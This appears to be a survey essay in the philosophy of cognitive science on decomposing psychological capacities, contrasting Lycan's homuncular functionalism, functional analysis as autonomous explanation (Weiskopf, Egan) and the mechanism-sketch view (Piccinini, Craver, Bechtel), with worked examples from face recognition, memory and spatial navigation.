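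Lycan decomposed the analyser further but not the librarian. The analyser is the easier case, because light has to strike something, so its decomposition soon reaches chemistry. The librarian's job can also be divided, even though it is the part that seems to know people. It could compare the new code with each stored code square by square, count the disagreements, and pick the code with the fewest, provided that number is low enough to count as a match. Dennett's simplest homunculi could compare, count and pick without knowing anyone.

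The part that does the counting is an adder, and it would work the same way if it totaled grocery prices instead of mismatched squares. Described as an adder, it has a function but not a psychological one. It helps to explain recognition when we describe it as measuring how far this face differs from a remembered one. A defender of Lycan can say that both descriptions are true and that every part, however small, can be described in the second way. But whatever is psychological in that description comes from the larger parts it mentions. Once we know that the adder adds correctly, learning how it is wired doesn't help us understand how the system tells a friend from a stranger.

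### Dividing a part and identifying it

Johnson thinks that one step in Lycan's descent is an identification rather than a division. Investigators can divide a capacity into simpler capacities, or a physical system into smaller physical things, but they make an identification when they say which physical things have a certain capacity. Cummins draws the same distinction when he contrasts analysis with instantiation. A neuroscientist who says that a certain thousand cells are the librarian has not divided the librarian, because the thousand cells together are the whole of it.

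Johnson compares two lists. The first contains atoms, molecules and a cell, which are different things, with the smaller making up the larger. The second contains a stretch of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information, which are the same thing under different descriptions, so the gene is not a part of the carrier. He argues that psychological capacities and neural activity are related like the items in the second list. A psychological capacity has no "stuff" of its own besides the neural activity, so it cannot occupy a higher level of nature.

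Lycan could fairly reply that this last argument would also rule out a level Johnson accepts. Johnson puts cells above molecules, even though a cell has no stuff of its own besides its molecules. Lycan could also accept that the librarian is a particular group of a thousand cells and then divide that group further. Some of the cells may compare squares while others count. Johnson's own example of a carrier of hereditary information allows this kind of division. A gene that codes for a protein contains triplets of chemical "letters", most of which specify one of the protein's building blocks, so the gene's smaller parts have jobs in carrying the information.

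Johnson's better argument is about evidence. We can identify the pumper of blood with an organ, the heart, but Lycan pointed to no physical device that is the face recogniser. Without one, we don't know that the divisions of the task match any divisions of the tissue. Jobs and tissue need not correspond one to one, so a perfect analysis of the librarian's task and a perfect analysis of the tissue could still share no intermediate parts. Whether they share any is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between capacities.

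Johnson's alternative puts parts and descriptions on separate scales. One scale orders things in nature by composition and gives a level only to things that interact in regular and predictable ways. Within the brain, these are cells, molecules and atoms. The other scale uses Marr's three levels to order descriptions of a single process. Cognitive psychology describes the task at the top level, cognitive science describes a procedure at the middle level, and neurobiology describes the activity of cells, which also appear on the first scale, at the bottom level. Johnson adds that some of this activity is molecular, since changes in molecules alter how cells respond. Psychology therefore describes what cells do, and moving from psychology to neurobiology changes the description without moving to a smaller part.

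On this model, the viewpoint locator and the librarian belong to a description of the procedure, and may or may not correspond to anything in the brain. This helps psychologists avoid mistaking a flow chart for anatomy. The drawback is that Johnson leaves brain areas off the scale of parts, arguing that only their neurons interact. Lycan could answer that neurons mostly interact by releasing and receiving molecules, so by the same reasoning only molecules interact. Johnson might say that a neuron fires as a unit and a brain area does not. But a group of cells can be a component without firing all at once, as long as it contributes as a group. If Johnson's scale excludes such groups from the start, it cannot help us find out whether one of them does the librarian's job.

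The boundary between the upper two levels of description is not very firm either. Klaus Scherer holds that an emotional reaction depends on a cognitive evaluation of the situation, while Jenefer Robinson holds that a simpler, automatic appraisal triggers it. Johnson uses this disagreement as an example of a dispute about what the capacity is, but it also looks like a dispute about how people come to have emotions.

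### Whether the parts must be less clever

Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, rejects Lycan and Dennett's shared view that homunculi must become simpler. She argues that explanations outside psychology often give a part the same capacity as the whole. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Scientists also ascribe memory to molecules, neural circuits and whole animals. If it is harmless elsewhere to give a part the same capacity as the whole, forbidding it in psychology requires a special reason.

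Her claim that planets rotate partly because their atomic nuclei do is a weak example, because nuclei spin in all directions and contribute almost nothing to a planet's rotation. The camshaft is a better example, and it shows when repetition is harmless. Lifting the valves helps to lift boxes by letting gases in and out of the engine. The two liftings have different objects, so the explanation would still work if we called one of them something else. Similarly, a person might remember a telephone number partly because one component remembers its first digit. But if a component remembered the whole number and did everything else the person does with it, we would still have the same abilities to explain.

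Elliott Sober defended part of this position in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982). If surgeons discovered intelligent little men in someone's head, he wrote, this would explain a good deal about how that person avoids walking into walls. The theory is outrageously false, but it has explanatory content. A little man looking at someone's retinal images might even explain why that person sees a particular page at a particular moment. But the little man could not explain what *seeing* is, because he sees too. Sober thought this was why homunculi have to be stupid.

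Figdor's answer is that stupidity is only one way to explain what a capacity is. Nobody finds rotation mysterious in planets or in ballerinas, because we are familiar with it from spinning tops and have equations that settle what is rotating. She argues that psychology is acquiring equations that can play this role. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options, such as whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. Evidence accumulates, with random noise, until the total reaches one of two thresholds. In the simplest version, the total starts at zero and drifts towards the correct threshold at rate *v*, the noise has size *s*, and the thresholds lie at +*a* and −*a*. Then

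probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If *v* and *s* are both 1, a threshold of 1 gives 88% correct choices in an average of 0.76 units of time. A threshold of 2 gives 98%, but takes 1.93 units. The model thus captures the familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy. Researchers have also used it to study whether a genetic flaw affects decisions in fruit flies, and Figdor stresses that its fit to flies was a matter for experiment. If it fitted some part of a brain, she thinks we could have grounds for saying that the part makes decisions.

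Fitting the equations cannot be enough on its own to show that a component decides. The same equations describe a speck of dust in slowly flowing water, which molecules jostle until it touches one of two barriers, and the speck does not decide anything. The model is a model of deciding because the accumulating quantity is *evidence* about something, such as whether a picture shows a face. Equations of rotation can describe rotation without any quantity being about something else. Figdor accepts that the words we use to interpret a model may change their meaning when we apply it to a new domain, and that we infer psychological capacities from behaviour. So her proposal can test for part of what we mean by "decides", but the rest needs an account of what the component's activity is about.

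She has still shown that cleverness need not decline at every step. If a person decides partly because some circuits decide, and a circuit decides partly because some of its cells do, we may learn something from each step. But the brain has a limited number of levels, so somewhere there is a smallest decider, whose parts do something other than deciding. An explanation of how anything in the brain decides has to include the step from that decider to its parts. Cleverness could decline steadily down to that step, as in Lycan's account, or stay the same for several levels and then drop suddenly. So we can't tell how psychological a part is from its size.

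### Clever neurons with their own concerns

Dennett later changed his mind about where decomposition reaches mindless parts. In his 2008 essay he wrote that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". Circuits in a computer receive all the power they need whatever they do, but he had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and raw materials and try to become influential in their networks. He still thought that a machine could in principle replace a neuron. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) says that Dennett's 2017 book places the truly mindless parts inside the neuron, among its motor proteins and microtubules.

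Gessell and De Brigard support the revision with findings that neurons are more complex than simple switches. Some neurons pass signals through direct junctions as well as across synapses, some release chemicals that influence entire circuits, and a single neuron may carry signals about more than one stimulus. This complexity does not by itself show that a neuron wants anything.

Gessell and De Brigard draw a consequence that matters more for Lycan's view. Suppose the best account of some network, built up from its neurons, is that it predicts whether a property *P* is present. A psychologist working down from memory may have found encoders and retrievers, and *P* may appear nowhere in that analysis. The network would then have a function, even a sophisticated one, but no known role in remembering. They offer this as a possibility and do not identify such a network. A neuron's competition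 for energy may explain how the neuron survives. It would help explain face recognition if, for example, the competition determined which differences between faces the network learned to register.

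## The view that psychological analysis can stop before the physical parts

Lycan needed the psychologist's divisions to lead eventually to nerve cells. Other philosophers think that an analysis can explain a capacity without identifying which part of the brain does what, so a psychologist who stops well above the level of cells may still have a complete explanation. Their opponents reply that such an analysis is only the outline of an explanation until someone fills in the parts.

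### Analysing a capacity without finding its parts

Someone who looks at a bright bulb and then at a wall sees an afterimage on the wall. If she walks towards the wall, the afterimage seems to shrink. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), recounts how Cummins analysed this in his 1983 book. The viewer can tell whether an object is in sight, register the size of its image on her retina, judge its distance, and compute its apparent size from the image and the distance. By simple geometry, an image that covers an angle *θ* at a distance *d* matches an object of width

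*w* = 2*d* × tan(*θ*/2)

The afterimage always covers the same patch of retina, so *θ* stays fixed and the apparent width decreases as the distance decreases. An afterimage five degrees across looks about 17 centimetres wide on a wall two metres away, and half that at one metre. The explanation includes several abilities and a calculation, but no part of the viewer.

Cummins wrote that an analysis of this kind "seems to put no constraints at all" on how the system divides into components, but he also required evidence for the simpler abilities that is independent of the analysis. If we explain a child's long division partly by her ability to multiply, we should be able to find her multiplying when she is not dividing. Weiskopf argues that we can use such evidence to distinguish a correct analysis from a merely possible one, even if nobody locates the abilities in the brain.

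As Cummins recognised, a complete theory still has to explain how the system realises the capacity, because very different systems can produce the same results. Besides multiplying machines, his examples included parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. In 1992 Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata showed how to take any parser written in a certain programming language and build a neural network that produces the same parses. No one could tell from the parses alone which of the two systems produced them.

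### One capacity in different kinds of machinery

Fodor gave the best-known reason for leaving the machinery out. In a 1974 paper, he defended the independence of psychology by appealing to *multiple realisation*, the idea that physically different things can have the same psychological property. For example, a person and a pocket calculator can both add, but a theory that explained addition in terms of transistors would not apply to the person. If we want generalisations that hold across different machinery, we have a reason to state them in terms of functions.

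Critics doubt that there are many such generalisations. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two systems are not really different realisations if they share the properties that matter to how they perform a task. If they don't share those properties, the only generalisations that cover both will be as dull as the claim that all mousetraps catch mice. In 2008 Colin Klein compared psychological kinds with brittleness. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but almost nothing metallurgists have learned about brittle steel applies to brittle glass.

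Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, replies that neither objection applies to addition. Calculators and brains almost certainly add in different ways, but knowing that a system adds lets us predict what it will do with an enormous range of numbers, which is not dull. Facts about the calculator's sums also carry over to the brain, so it doesn't matter that facts about its circuits do not.

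Her reply works well for a task that mathematicians have already defined for every input, but less well for recognising a friend, since we have no independent rule that gives the right answer for every face. The facts that carry over from the calculator to the person also concern only correct answers. A person's typical slips and hesitations probably depend on how people in particular do sums. So multiple realisation is a better reason to stop early when we want to explain success at a task than when we want to explain how someone performs it.

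### A recogniser whose parts do not match the brain's

Weiskopf bases his case for stopping early on models that psychologists have built. One of them, JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), which John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992, recognises objects from line drawings. It treats an object as an arrangement of simple solid shapes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, which Biederman called *geons*. Suppose the drawing shows a lamp with a wide cylindrical shade on a slim square post. The model processes the drawing in seven layers.

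| Layer | What the units represent | In the lamp's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edges | the outlines of shade and post |
| 2 | points where edges meet, axes of symmetry, filled regions | the post's corners, an upright axis through each part |
| 3 | attributes of geons | large, squat and curved in cross-section; small, elongated and straight-sided |
| 4 and 5 | relations between geons | one above the other |
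| 6 | a geon together with its relations | a squat cylinder above something; a slim block below something |
| 7 | whole objects | a lamp |

The third layer must represent which properties belong to which geon. A candle standing on a box also consists of a cylinder above a block, but its cylinder is small and elongated, and its block is large and squat. If the units for "large", "small", "squat", "elongated", "curved" and "straight" were simply all active, the activity would be the same for the candle as for the lamp. JIM distinguishes the two objects by making units that describe the same geon fire together, so "large" fires in step with "curved" for the lamp and with "straight" for the candle.

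Like people, JIM recognizes an object about as well when its picture is resized, moved or reversed left to right, but does worse when the picture is rotated in the plane of the page. The model's structure suggests why. JIM uses relations between parts, such as one being above another, which a lamp keeps when it is made smaller but loses when it is turned on its side.

Weiskopf argues that JIM can explain recognition even if its elements do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. The second layer contains three networks, one each for meeting points, axes and filled regions. The visual cortex may not have three corresponding areas, and the brain probably takes several steps to get from finding edges to finding the points where they meet. He calls this kind of division *functional abstraction*. It groups processes by what they do, and the groups may cut across anatomical boundaries. On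 his view, the model requires only that some stable organisation in the brain performs each layer's function.

To make JIM's units fire together, Hummel and Biederman relied on "fast enabling links", which have no other function and carry signals at infinite speed, which is impossible. They knew that this was false of the brain, and Weiskopf calls the links a fiction. Distant groups of nerve cells do seem to synchronise, but not through special connections. Weiskopf distinguishes the links from gaps that modellers hope to fill later. JIM also has a gap of this kind, since it cannot find axes of symmetry and someone has to enter them by hand.

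The idealisation is harmless as long as real signals are fast enough to keep the lamp's two parts distinct. If signals were too slow to do this for objects with many parts, people would mix up the parts' attributes, and signal speed would explain a psychological finding. An idealisation can therefore be harmless in explaining people's ability to recognise lamps and still leave out what explains their mistakes.

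The worry about decomposition is usually that some parts will have a function but no bearing on psychology. With JIM, the worry is the converse, that a role might bear on psychology but belong to no separate part. If nothing in the brain corresponds to that role, why should we think it is real?

### Testing for a component without locating it

Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2017), answers that experimenters can manipulate such components. His example is the phonological loop in Alan Baddeley's model of working memory. Working memory holds a few items in mind for a short time. The loop consists of a store for speech sounds and silent rehearsal, which refreshes the store. Rehearsal also turns written words into sounds so that they can enter the store.

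If people hold words in mind as sounds, they should confuse words that sound similar, and they do. The list "man, cat, map, cab, can" is harder to remember than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", while similarity of meaning has no such effect. People also remember much less if they have to keep repeating an irrelevant word, which occupies the rehearsal process. Most tellingly, when people read a list while repeating a word, similar-sounding items are no harder than others, as we should expect if the written words never become sounds.

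Weiskopf concludes that the loop meets the philosopher John Campbell's standard for a control variable, which is something we can change systematically to make large and specific differences to an outcome. Weiskopf would give up Baddeley's model for a better one. He argues that behavioural experiments can give us reason to believe in a component before anyone knows where it is, or whether it is in one place.

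These experiments do not show that the store is a single thing, because several processes could share its sensitivity to sound and its dependence on rehearsal. But the same is true of many components that scientists have located, and further experiments could separate the processes.

### Explaining a capacity by the function it computes

Egan's argument is about functions in the mathematical sense, meaning rules that assign an output to each input. Many theories in cognitive neuroscience explain a capacity by identifying which function a system computes and how computing it helps in the normal environment. She calls this *function-theoretic explanation*.

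One of her examples is the ability to keep the eyes still. Between jumps from one point to another, people can hold their eyes in almost any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. The brain apparently remembers where the eyes are pointing. In models that Sebastian Seung published in the late 1990s, a network in the brainstem receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and adds them up over time:

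eye position = starting position + ∫ velocity d*t*

If the eyes start at the centre, jump ten degrees to the right and then jump four degrees back, the total is six degrees to the right.

Every unit in Seung's network connects to every other, and any of them can receive incoming signals. No single unit or subset of units represents an eye position. The activity of the whole network can remain steady in many patterns. These patterns form a continuous line, and each point on the line represents one eye position. An incoming signal pushes the activity off the line, and it then settles at a new point on the line.

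Egan uses the example to argue against a requirement that David Kaplan and Craver put forward in 2011. They held that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables match components, activities and organisation in the mechanism, and the relations between the variables match causal relations between the components. In Seung's model, eye position matches a state of the whole network. The whole network is not one of its own components, so Egan concludes that a good explanation can fail the requirement.

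Kaplan told her that a model only has to match some of its variables to components. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but eye position, the quantity the network exists to remember, would still match no component. Decomposing the network yields units that each have a function, helping to keep the activity steady, but none of them remembers a position. The connections between units could still matter to psychology, because if the steady states were slightly unstable, the eyes would drift, and explaining the drift would require looking at the connections.

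Egan also thinks that a function provides a standard of correctness, which a description of the machinery lacks. Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise proposed that the brain guides a reach by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. If a cup is at (30, 40) and the hand is at (10, 15), the hand should move by (20, 25). A drunk person's hand may overshoot because the system got the subtraction wrong. A physical description gives the sequence of states, but a state counts as a mistake only if the system was supposed to be subtracting. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, but we do not say that a planet has miscalculated its orbit, because planets have no cognitive success for a calculation to explain.

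### The argument that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that psychology has no independence of this sort. On their view, a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some of the mechanism's structure. When investigators supply the missing structure, they have a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, an announcement of the paper, Piccinini described functional analyses as "just elliptical mechanistic explanations".

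Their argument starts from the premise that an explanation must reveal the causal structure of the system. Any simpler capacities it lists must belong to something in the system. If we cannot connect them with components, the list does not reveal the causal structure, because it might describe, in words that Weiskopf quotes, "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities or merely possible causal structures".

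A psychological analysis limits which structures could perform the functions it describes. Piccinini and Craver use the example of beliefs and desires, which play different roles in producing action. A system with both needs some way to keep them apart. It might have a separate memory store for each, or one store in which each item is tagged as a belief or a desire. The structures a system has also limit which analyses can be true of it. If investigators could rule out separate stores, tags and every other way of keeping beliefs and desires apart, they would have to give up the analysis. Piccinini and Craver therefore describe the search for mechanistic details as crucial for separating correct functional explanations from incorrect ones.

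In the last step, Piccinini and Craver argue that nothing acts without some structure, and that a component's structure matters to the explanation because of what the component does. They infer that a description of only what components do is incomplete. In their view, psychology and neuroscience describe different aspects of the same mechanisms, so neither has a distinct kind of explanation. Piccinini and Craver do not require each component to occupy one place or have one job, and they allow that its structure may be too diffuse to describe neatly.

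Piccinini and Craver's argument does not make psychology dispensable. They deny only that a sketch is a complete explanation. A sketch can still be correct and useful, and the complete explanation would contain it.

### Replies about parts and completeness

Weiskopf thinks that the concession about diffuse components weakens Piccinini and Craver's position too much. If a component has to be a fairly distinct physical thing, many good psychological models do not describe mechanisms. But if it can be a process scattered across the brain that nobody can describe, it is hard to think of a complex physical system that isn't a mechanism, and we learn little by calling psychological explanation mechanistic. He also reads the example of beliefs and desires differently. The analysis fits separate stores and tags equally well, and he takes this to show that it depends only loosely on structure. Both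 readings are partly right, because the analysis rules out some structures but leaves open the choice that a neuroscientist would most want to settle.

His reply to the charge of incompleteness distinguishes adding detail to a model at the same level, such as how JIM finds axes of symmetry instead of having them entered by hand, from moving down a level to explain how nerve cells carry out that procedure. Adding detail at the same level can fill every gap in the psychological description, while moving down answers a new question. Similarly, a biologist explaining how a nerve cell transports certain signalling molecules may need to know that ribosomes make them, but she doesn't need to know how ribosomes work unless she also asks how quickly the cell can replace its supply.

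Weiskopf also separates the evidence for an explanation from its content. A brain scan may be evidence that a psychological model is right, but the model does not have to mention the brain to explain. He does not think that stopping the analysis before the physical parts makes the last components mysterious. Explaining how the brain implements them is a further task that can be done later.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, lists Barrett (2014) and Shapiro (2017) with Weiskopf among those who think functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation because it leaves out structure. She reports that Shapiro's case rests on an experiment by Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one of two levers to say whether the test number had been on the list.

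If people compared the test number with one remembered number at a time and stopped when they found a match, they should answer "yes" faster than "no". With a list of six, they would need six comparisons if the number were absent but only 3.5 on average if it were present. Sternberg found no such difference in speed. He concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding a match, which explains why "yes" answers are not faster. Shapiro denies that naming the cells involved would improve this explanation.

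Sternberg's explanation might still be wrong. If people compared all the numbers at once, and each comparison slowed down as the list grew, "yes" and "no" answers could also take equally long. Findings about the brain might help us choose between these explanations, which supports Piccinini and Craver's point about separating correct analyses from incorrect ones. But this doesn't mean that the correct explanation would have to mention the brain.

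### Tasks with a structure of their own

Rumana accepts part of this criticism and tries to save the rest of the sketch argument. She concedes that the argument fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, because the same functions may occur in different machinery, and that it fails when we ask, as Shapiro does, why a response had one feature and not another. She thinks it succeeds when we want to explain everything about one response on one occasion. In that case, the parts themselves made a difference, as well as what they did, so an explanation that omits them is incomplete.

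Her own reason for thinking that functional analysis may still be distinct concerns the task. We want to know how a participant in Sternberg's experiment managed to pull the *correct* lever, and which lever is correct depends on a chain of facts outside his head. Ink marks form numerals, the numerals stand for numbers, the test number is or isn't among those listed, one lever stands for the true answer, and the instructions make pulling that lever correct. If Sternberg had swapped the meanings of the levers, the same pull by the same muscles would have been wrong.

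The participant's mechanism has steps that correspond to this chain. He takes in the marks, represents the numbers, works out whether the test number is among them, reaches a verdict and pulls a lever. Rumana first describes the correspondence as a homomorphism, a mapping *f* that preserves the way elements combine:

*f*(*x* • *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∗ *f*(*y*)

Here • combines elements of the task and ∗ combines elements of the mechanism. She points out that this condition is weak, since any two chains of five steps would meet it, so she adds that each step in the mechanism must *register* the matching step in the task. Roughly, the task places demands on the whole participant, and a component registers one of them by meeting it for the participant. A functional analysis explains correct responses by describing this match between task and mechanism, and a description of the mechanism alone leaves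 out the task.

The proposal depends on whether tasks have a structure independent of the mechanisms that perform them. Rumana believes they do, but argues only that if they do, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. She thinks a philosopher who holds that a correct response is just whatever the mechanism does, or evolved to do, should accept the restricted sketch argument. But people did not evolve to pull the levers in Sternberg's experiment, so that philosopher would probably have to appeal to how people in general give and follow instructions. The task would then still depend on mechanisms, but some of them would be in other people's heads, so an account of the participant's own parts would still not explain why his response was correct.

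Even if Rumana is right, we cannot determine where psychology ends from the structure of the task. Sternberg's instructions do not require people to search the rest of the list after finding a match. Searching the whole list is a detail of how people do the task, and it is the finding that made the experiment interesting to psychologists.

### The disputed premise, and where it allows analysis to stop

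Weiskopf and Egan agree with Piccinini and Craver that something physical carries out each psychological capacity and that evidence about the brain can count for or against an analysis. The dispute is over whether an explanation of a capacity is incomplete until it describes the structures that carry out the simpler capacities. Piccinini and Craver hold that it is, which Weiskopf denies. Egan grants that we cannot *fully* explain cognition without the neural mechanisms, but she denies that a function-theoretic explanation gets its explanatory force from them.

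Her position shows that accepting the premise means confusing a complete account of a system with an adequate explanation of one thing it does. A complete account of a person who recognises lamps would include their nerve cells and the molecules in those cells. Weiskopf argues that if leaving out a lower level always made an explanation a mere sketch, neuroscience would consist of sketches too. Piccinini and Craver could demand only one level of structure below the psychological one, but they would then need a reason to stop there.

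Weiskopf holds that decomposition can stop when nothing more about a component would help explain cognition. Where that point falls depends on the question. We don't need to know how JIM's synchrony arises to explain why people recognise small lamps as easily as large ones, but we might need to know it to explain why they confuse the parts of complicated objects. Piccinini and Craver hold that a psychologist can stop at the same point for convenience, but that the result remains a sketch until someone identifies the structures.

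Rumana's restriction favours Weiskopf on psychological relevance. She thinks the sketch argument succeeds where an explanation has to include everything that made a difference to a single response. The blood supply to the participant's brain made such a difference. So the kind of completeness that best supports the argument also brings in parts that don't help explain how he remembered the numbers.

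## The view that mechanisms nest and each part is identified by its role

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver argues that a mechanism sketch should grow into a full explanation, which describes mechanisms nested inside one another. Each part of a mechanism is itself a mechanism, and investigators identify it by its role in the larger one. If he is right, repeated decomposition keeps yielding parts with roles. We can use his main example, spatial memory, to check whether those roles still help explain a psychological capacity when the part is a single molecule.

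### From a swimming mouse to a receptor

In a test that Richard Morris devised in the early 1980s, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse into a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. After practice, the animal swims straight to the platform from any side, guided by landmarks around the room. Craver explains this ability at four levels.

| Level | What happens there |
|---|---|
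| Mouse | finds its way to the platform |
| Hippocampus | forms a map of the surroundings |
| Synapse | grows stronger when the cells on both sides are active together |
| NMDA receptor | lets calcium into the receiving cell |

Some cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so their combined activity can serve as a map. Mapping a new place requires the connections between cells to change with experience. A *synapse* is a junction where one cell releases chemicals that affect another, and joint activity can strengthen it for hours or longer. The NMDA receptor, a channel in the receiving cell, in effect detects when both cells are active at once. A magnesium ion normally plugs the channel. Calcium can pass through only if the sending cell has released its chemical signal and the receiving cell is already active enough to drive out the magnesium. The calcium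 then sets off the changes that strengthen the synapse.

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, use "level" as Povich and Craver do, so that a component is at a lower level than the thing whose activity it helps to produce. They illustrate this with the eye, which turns light into a pattern of nerve signals. The lens focuses light on the retina, where rods and cones respond electrically. Inside a rod, light activates a protein called rhodopsin, which starts a chain of chemical reactions that closes sodium channels. Such a decomposition *bottoms out*, or stops, at items that nobody can decompose into further mechanisms. In practice, investigators often stop earlier, at parts they regard as unproblematic or lack the tools to take apart, and explanations rarely cover more than a few levels.

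### The test of mutual manipulability

A mouse's kidneys are parts of the mouse but not components of its spatial memory. Craver's test for telling components from other parts is *mutual manipulability*. Suppose that a system S does ψ (the mouse navigates) and that X, a part of S, does φ (the hippocampus forms a map). Craver counts X's φ-ing as a component of the mechanism if

- some change to X's φ-ing would change S's ψ-ing, and
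- some change to S's ψ-ing would change X's φ-ing.

Craver and Bechtel point out that scientists already damage or stimulate a part and observe the whole, and also get the whole to do something and observe the part, as in brain scanning. In 1996, for example, Susumu Tonegawa's group bred mice that lacked NMDA receptors in one region of the hippocampus, and these mice were poor at learning where the platform was in a water maze. To observe the part instead, researchers put an animal in a new environment and record how its hippocampal cells change their firing.

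Craver and Bechtel deny that a whole and its parts cause changes in each other, even though these experiments look like tests of cause and effect. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, whereas the activity of the hippocampus is part of the mouse's navigating. Causation also usually runs one way, as when a virus causes spots but the spots do not cause the infection, whereas a whole and its parts depend on each other. On their account, causes act only within a level, and parts at a lower level make up wholes at a higher one. When an experimenter sets a mouse swimming, light from the room affects its eyes, the eyes affect other nerve cells, and all this activity is part of navigating, so the whole mouse does not have to exert any extra influence on its cells.

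Craver and Bechtel warn that damage to a part may disrupt the whole only because the part is a background condition. The second half of the test helps exclude such parts, but the brain's blood supply passes both halves, because restricting it impairs performance and performing a task increases it.

A defender of the test could require that changing a component have a more specific effect on behaviour. For example, altering certain hippocampal cells might send the mouse to the wrong side of the pool, while reducing the blood supply to the hippocampus would impair everything it does. This requirement is sensible, but it works only if we already know which differences in behaviour we want to explain.

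### Whether relevance carries down from step to step

In Craver's example, each level is relevant to the one above, but the lowest level may not be relevant to the highest. Dewhurst and Isaac (2021) observe in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism* that being a component is arguably not transitive, meaning that a component of a component need not be a component of the whole mechanism.

As a hypothetical counterexample, suppose that a mouse's map forms normally as long as its synapses strengthen by at least 50%, and that they usually strengthen by 100%. Removing a certain enzyme reduces the strengthening to 90%. The enzyme makes a difference to the strengthening, and the strengthening makes a difference to the map, because no map would form without it. But removing the enzyme makes no difference to the map. Something similar can happen wherever a mechanism has a margin of safety.

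Experimenters have directly tested the NMDA receptor's role in navigation, so it is not a counterexample of this kind, but it raises another difficulty. Synapses in many parts of the nervous system use the same receptor, including some involved in learning to fear a sound. The receptor contributes to learning by detecting when two cells are active together, which helps explain how experience can link them. To explain why the mouse learns *places*, we also need to know which cells the synapse connects.

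One level further down, the magnesium ion explains how the receptor registers joint activity. Removing the ion would change the receptor's behaviour and probably the mouse's learning too. But an ion leaving a pore, described that way, is not a step in learning. Mutual manipulability can therefore show that something belongs to a mechanism without showing that its role is psychologically relevant.

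In *Mental Mechanisms*, Bechtel (2005) proposes a stricter rule, that only the operations one level down are directly relevant to a phenomenon. Lower levels explain how the parts perform those operations. So the hippocampal map explains navigation, and the synapses explain the map. The rule makes more sense as a claim about which description answers which question than as a denial that receptors affect navigation, since removing them impairs it. Applying the rule requires knowing what the operations one level down are, and Bechtel thinks cognitive scientists mostly do not know this.

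### The precedent from biochemistry

Bechtel compares their situation with that of nineteenth-century scientists trying to explain fermentation, the process by which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In 1789, Antoine Lavoisier described it as a redistribution of oxygen. Some of the carbon in the sugar gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the remainder loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. In modern notation:

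C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

The atoms balance, but the equation leaves out the steps in between. Chemists later treated glucose with alkalis and obtained three possible intermediates: methylglyoxal, glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone. The last two have the same formula, C₃H₆O₃, and differ only in how their atoms are arranged, so counting atoms could not distinguish them.

In 1897, Eduard Buchner discovered that yeast extracts can ferment sugar without whole cells. This encouraged researchers to look for the chemical steps, but they described those steps as fermentations too, asking, for example, whether methylglyoxal would *ferment* as rapidly as sugar. They had given up describing the steps in terms of elements, and their only other vocabulary was for the whole process. Explaining fermentation as a series of smaller fermentations would not have told them much.

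Organic chemists supplied better terms when they found that reactions add, remove or move whole groups of atoms, such as phosphate and carboxyl groups. Biochemists could then describe each step by what happens to a group. On the current understanding, yeast completes alcoholic fermentation by removing carbon dioxide from pyruvate and then adding hydrogen to what remains. Neither step is itself a fermentation, and much of biochemistry is working out how such steps fit together.

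### Where cognitive science gets its terms

According to Bechtel, cognitive scientists also borrow terms from too high or too low a level. When psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, they describe its operations in terms of what people do. Theories in which the mind manipulates sentence-like symbols do the same. Alan Turing modelled his abstract computer of 1936 on people whose job was to calculate by reading and writing symbols on paper, and later theorists placed both the symbols and the process that reads and writes them inside the head. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to talk aloud while solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, then built programs from the steps these people reported.

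Other theorists took their terms from the brain, basing the units of artificial neural networks loosely on nerve cells. Bechtel expects this to resemble Lavoisier's mistake. Nerve cells take part in mental operations, just as fermentation changes the elements in each compound, but he thinks the operations themselves probably involve larger parts.

He admits that operations inside the mind could resemble what people do, but he thinks this would be very unusual, because mechanisms generally work by organising parts to do together what none of them does alone. He also argues from evolution that distinctively human abilities arose largely by reorganising components that other primates have too, and that it would be peculiar if those components processed symbols in species that could not yet use symbols. This second argument is weaker, because an animal that never uses a word or a written sign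 might still have brain states that work like symbols, as Fodor's theory allows.

Higher-level terms can also explain more than Bechtel's comparison suggests. If someone cannot recall a name but picks it out at once from a list, it is informative to say that she stored it but failed to retrieve it. Chemists could not use "fermenting" to tell one step from another in this way. But "retrieving" still does not specify what changes in her brain between the question and the answer, which is the kind of description Bechtel wants.

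Bechtel suggests two ways to identify the operation a brain area performs. Investigators can find tasks that use the same area and ask what those tasks have in common, or study what the corresponding areas do in related species. Terrence Deacon noted that the prefrontal areas that control the human voice help monkeys inhibit learned associations, and suggested that such inhibition might be an early form of negation. The proposal is speculative, but inhibiting a learned association is the kind of operation Bechtel is looking for, since it is neither something we say speakers do nor something a single cell does.

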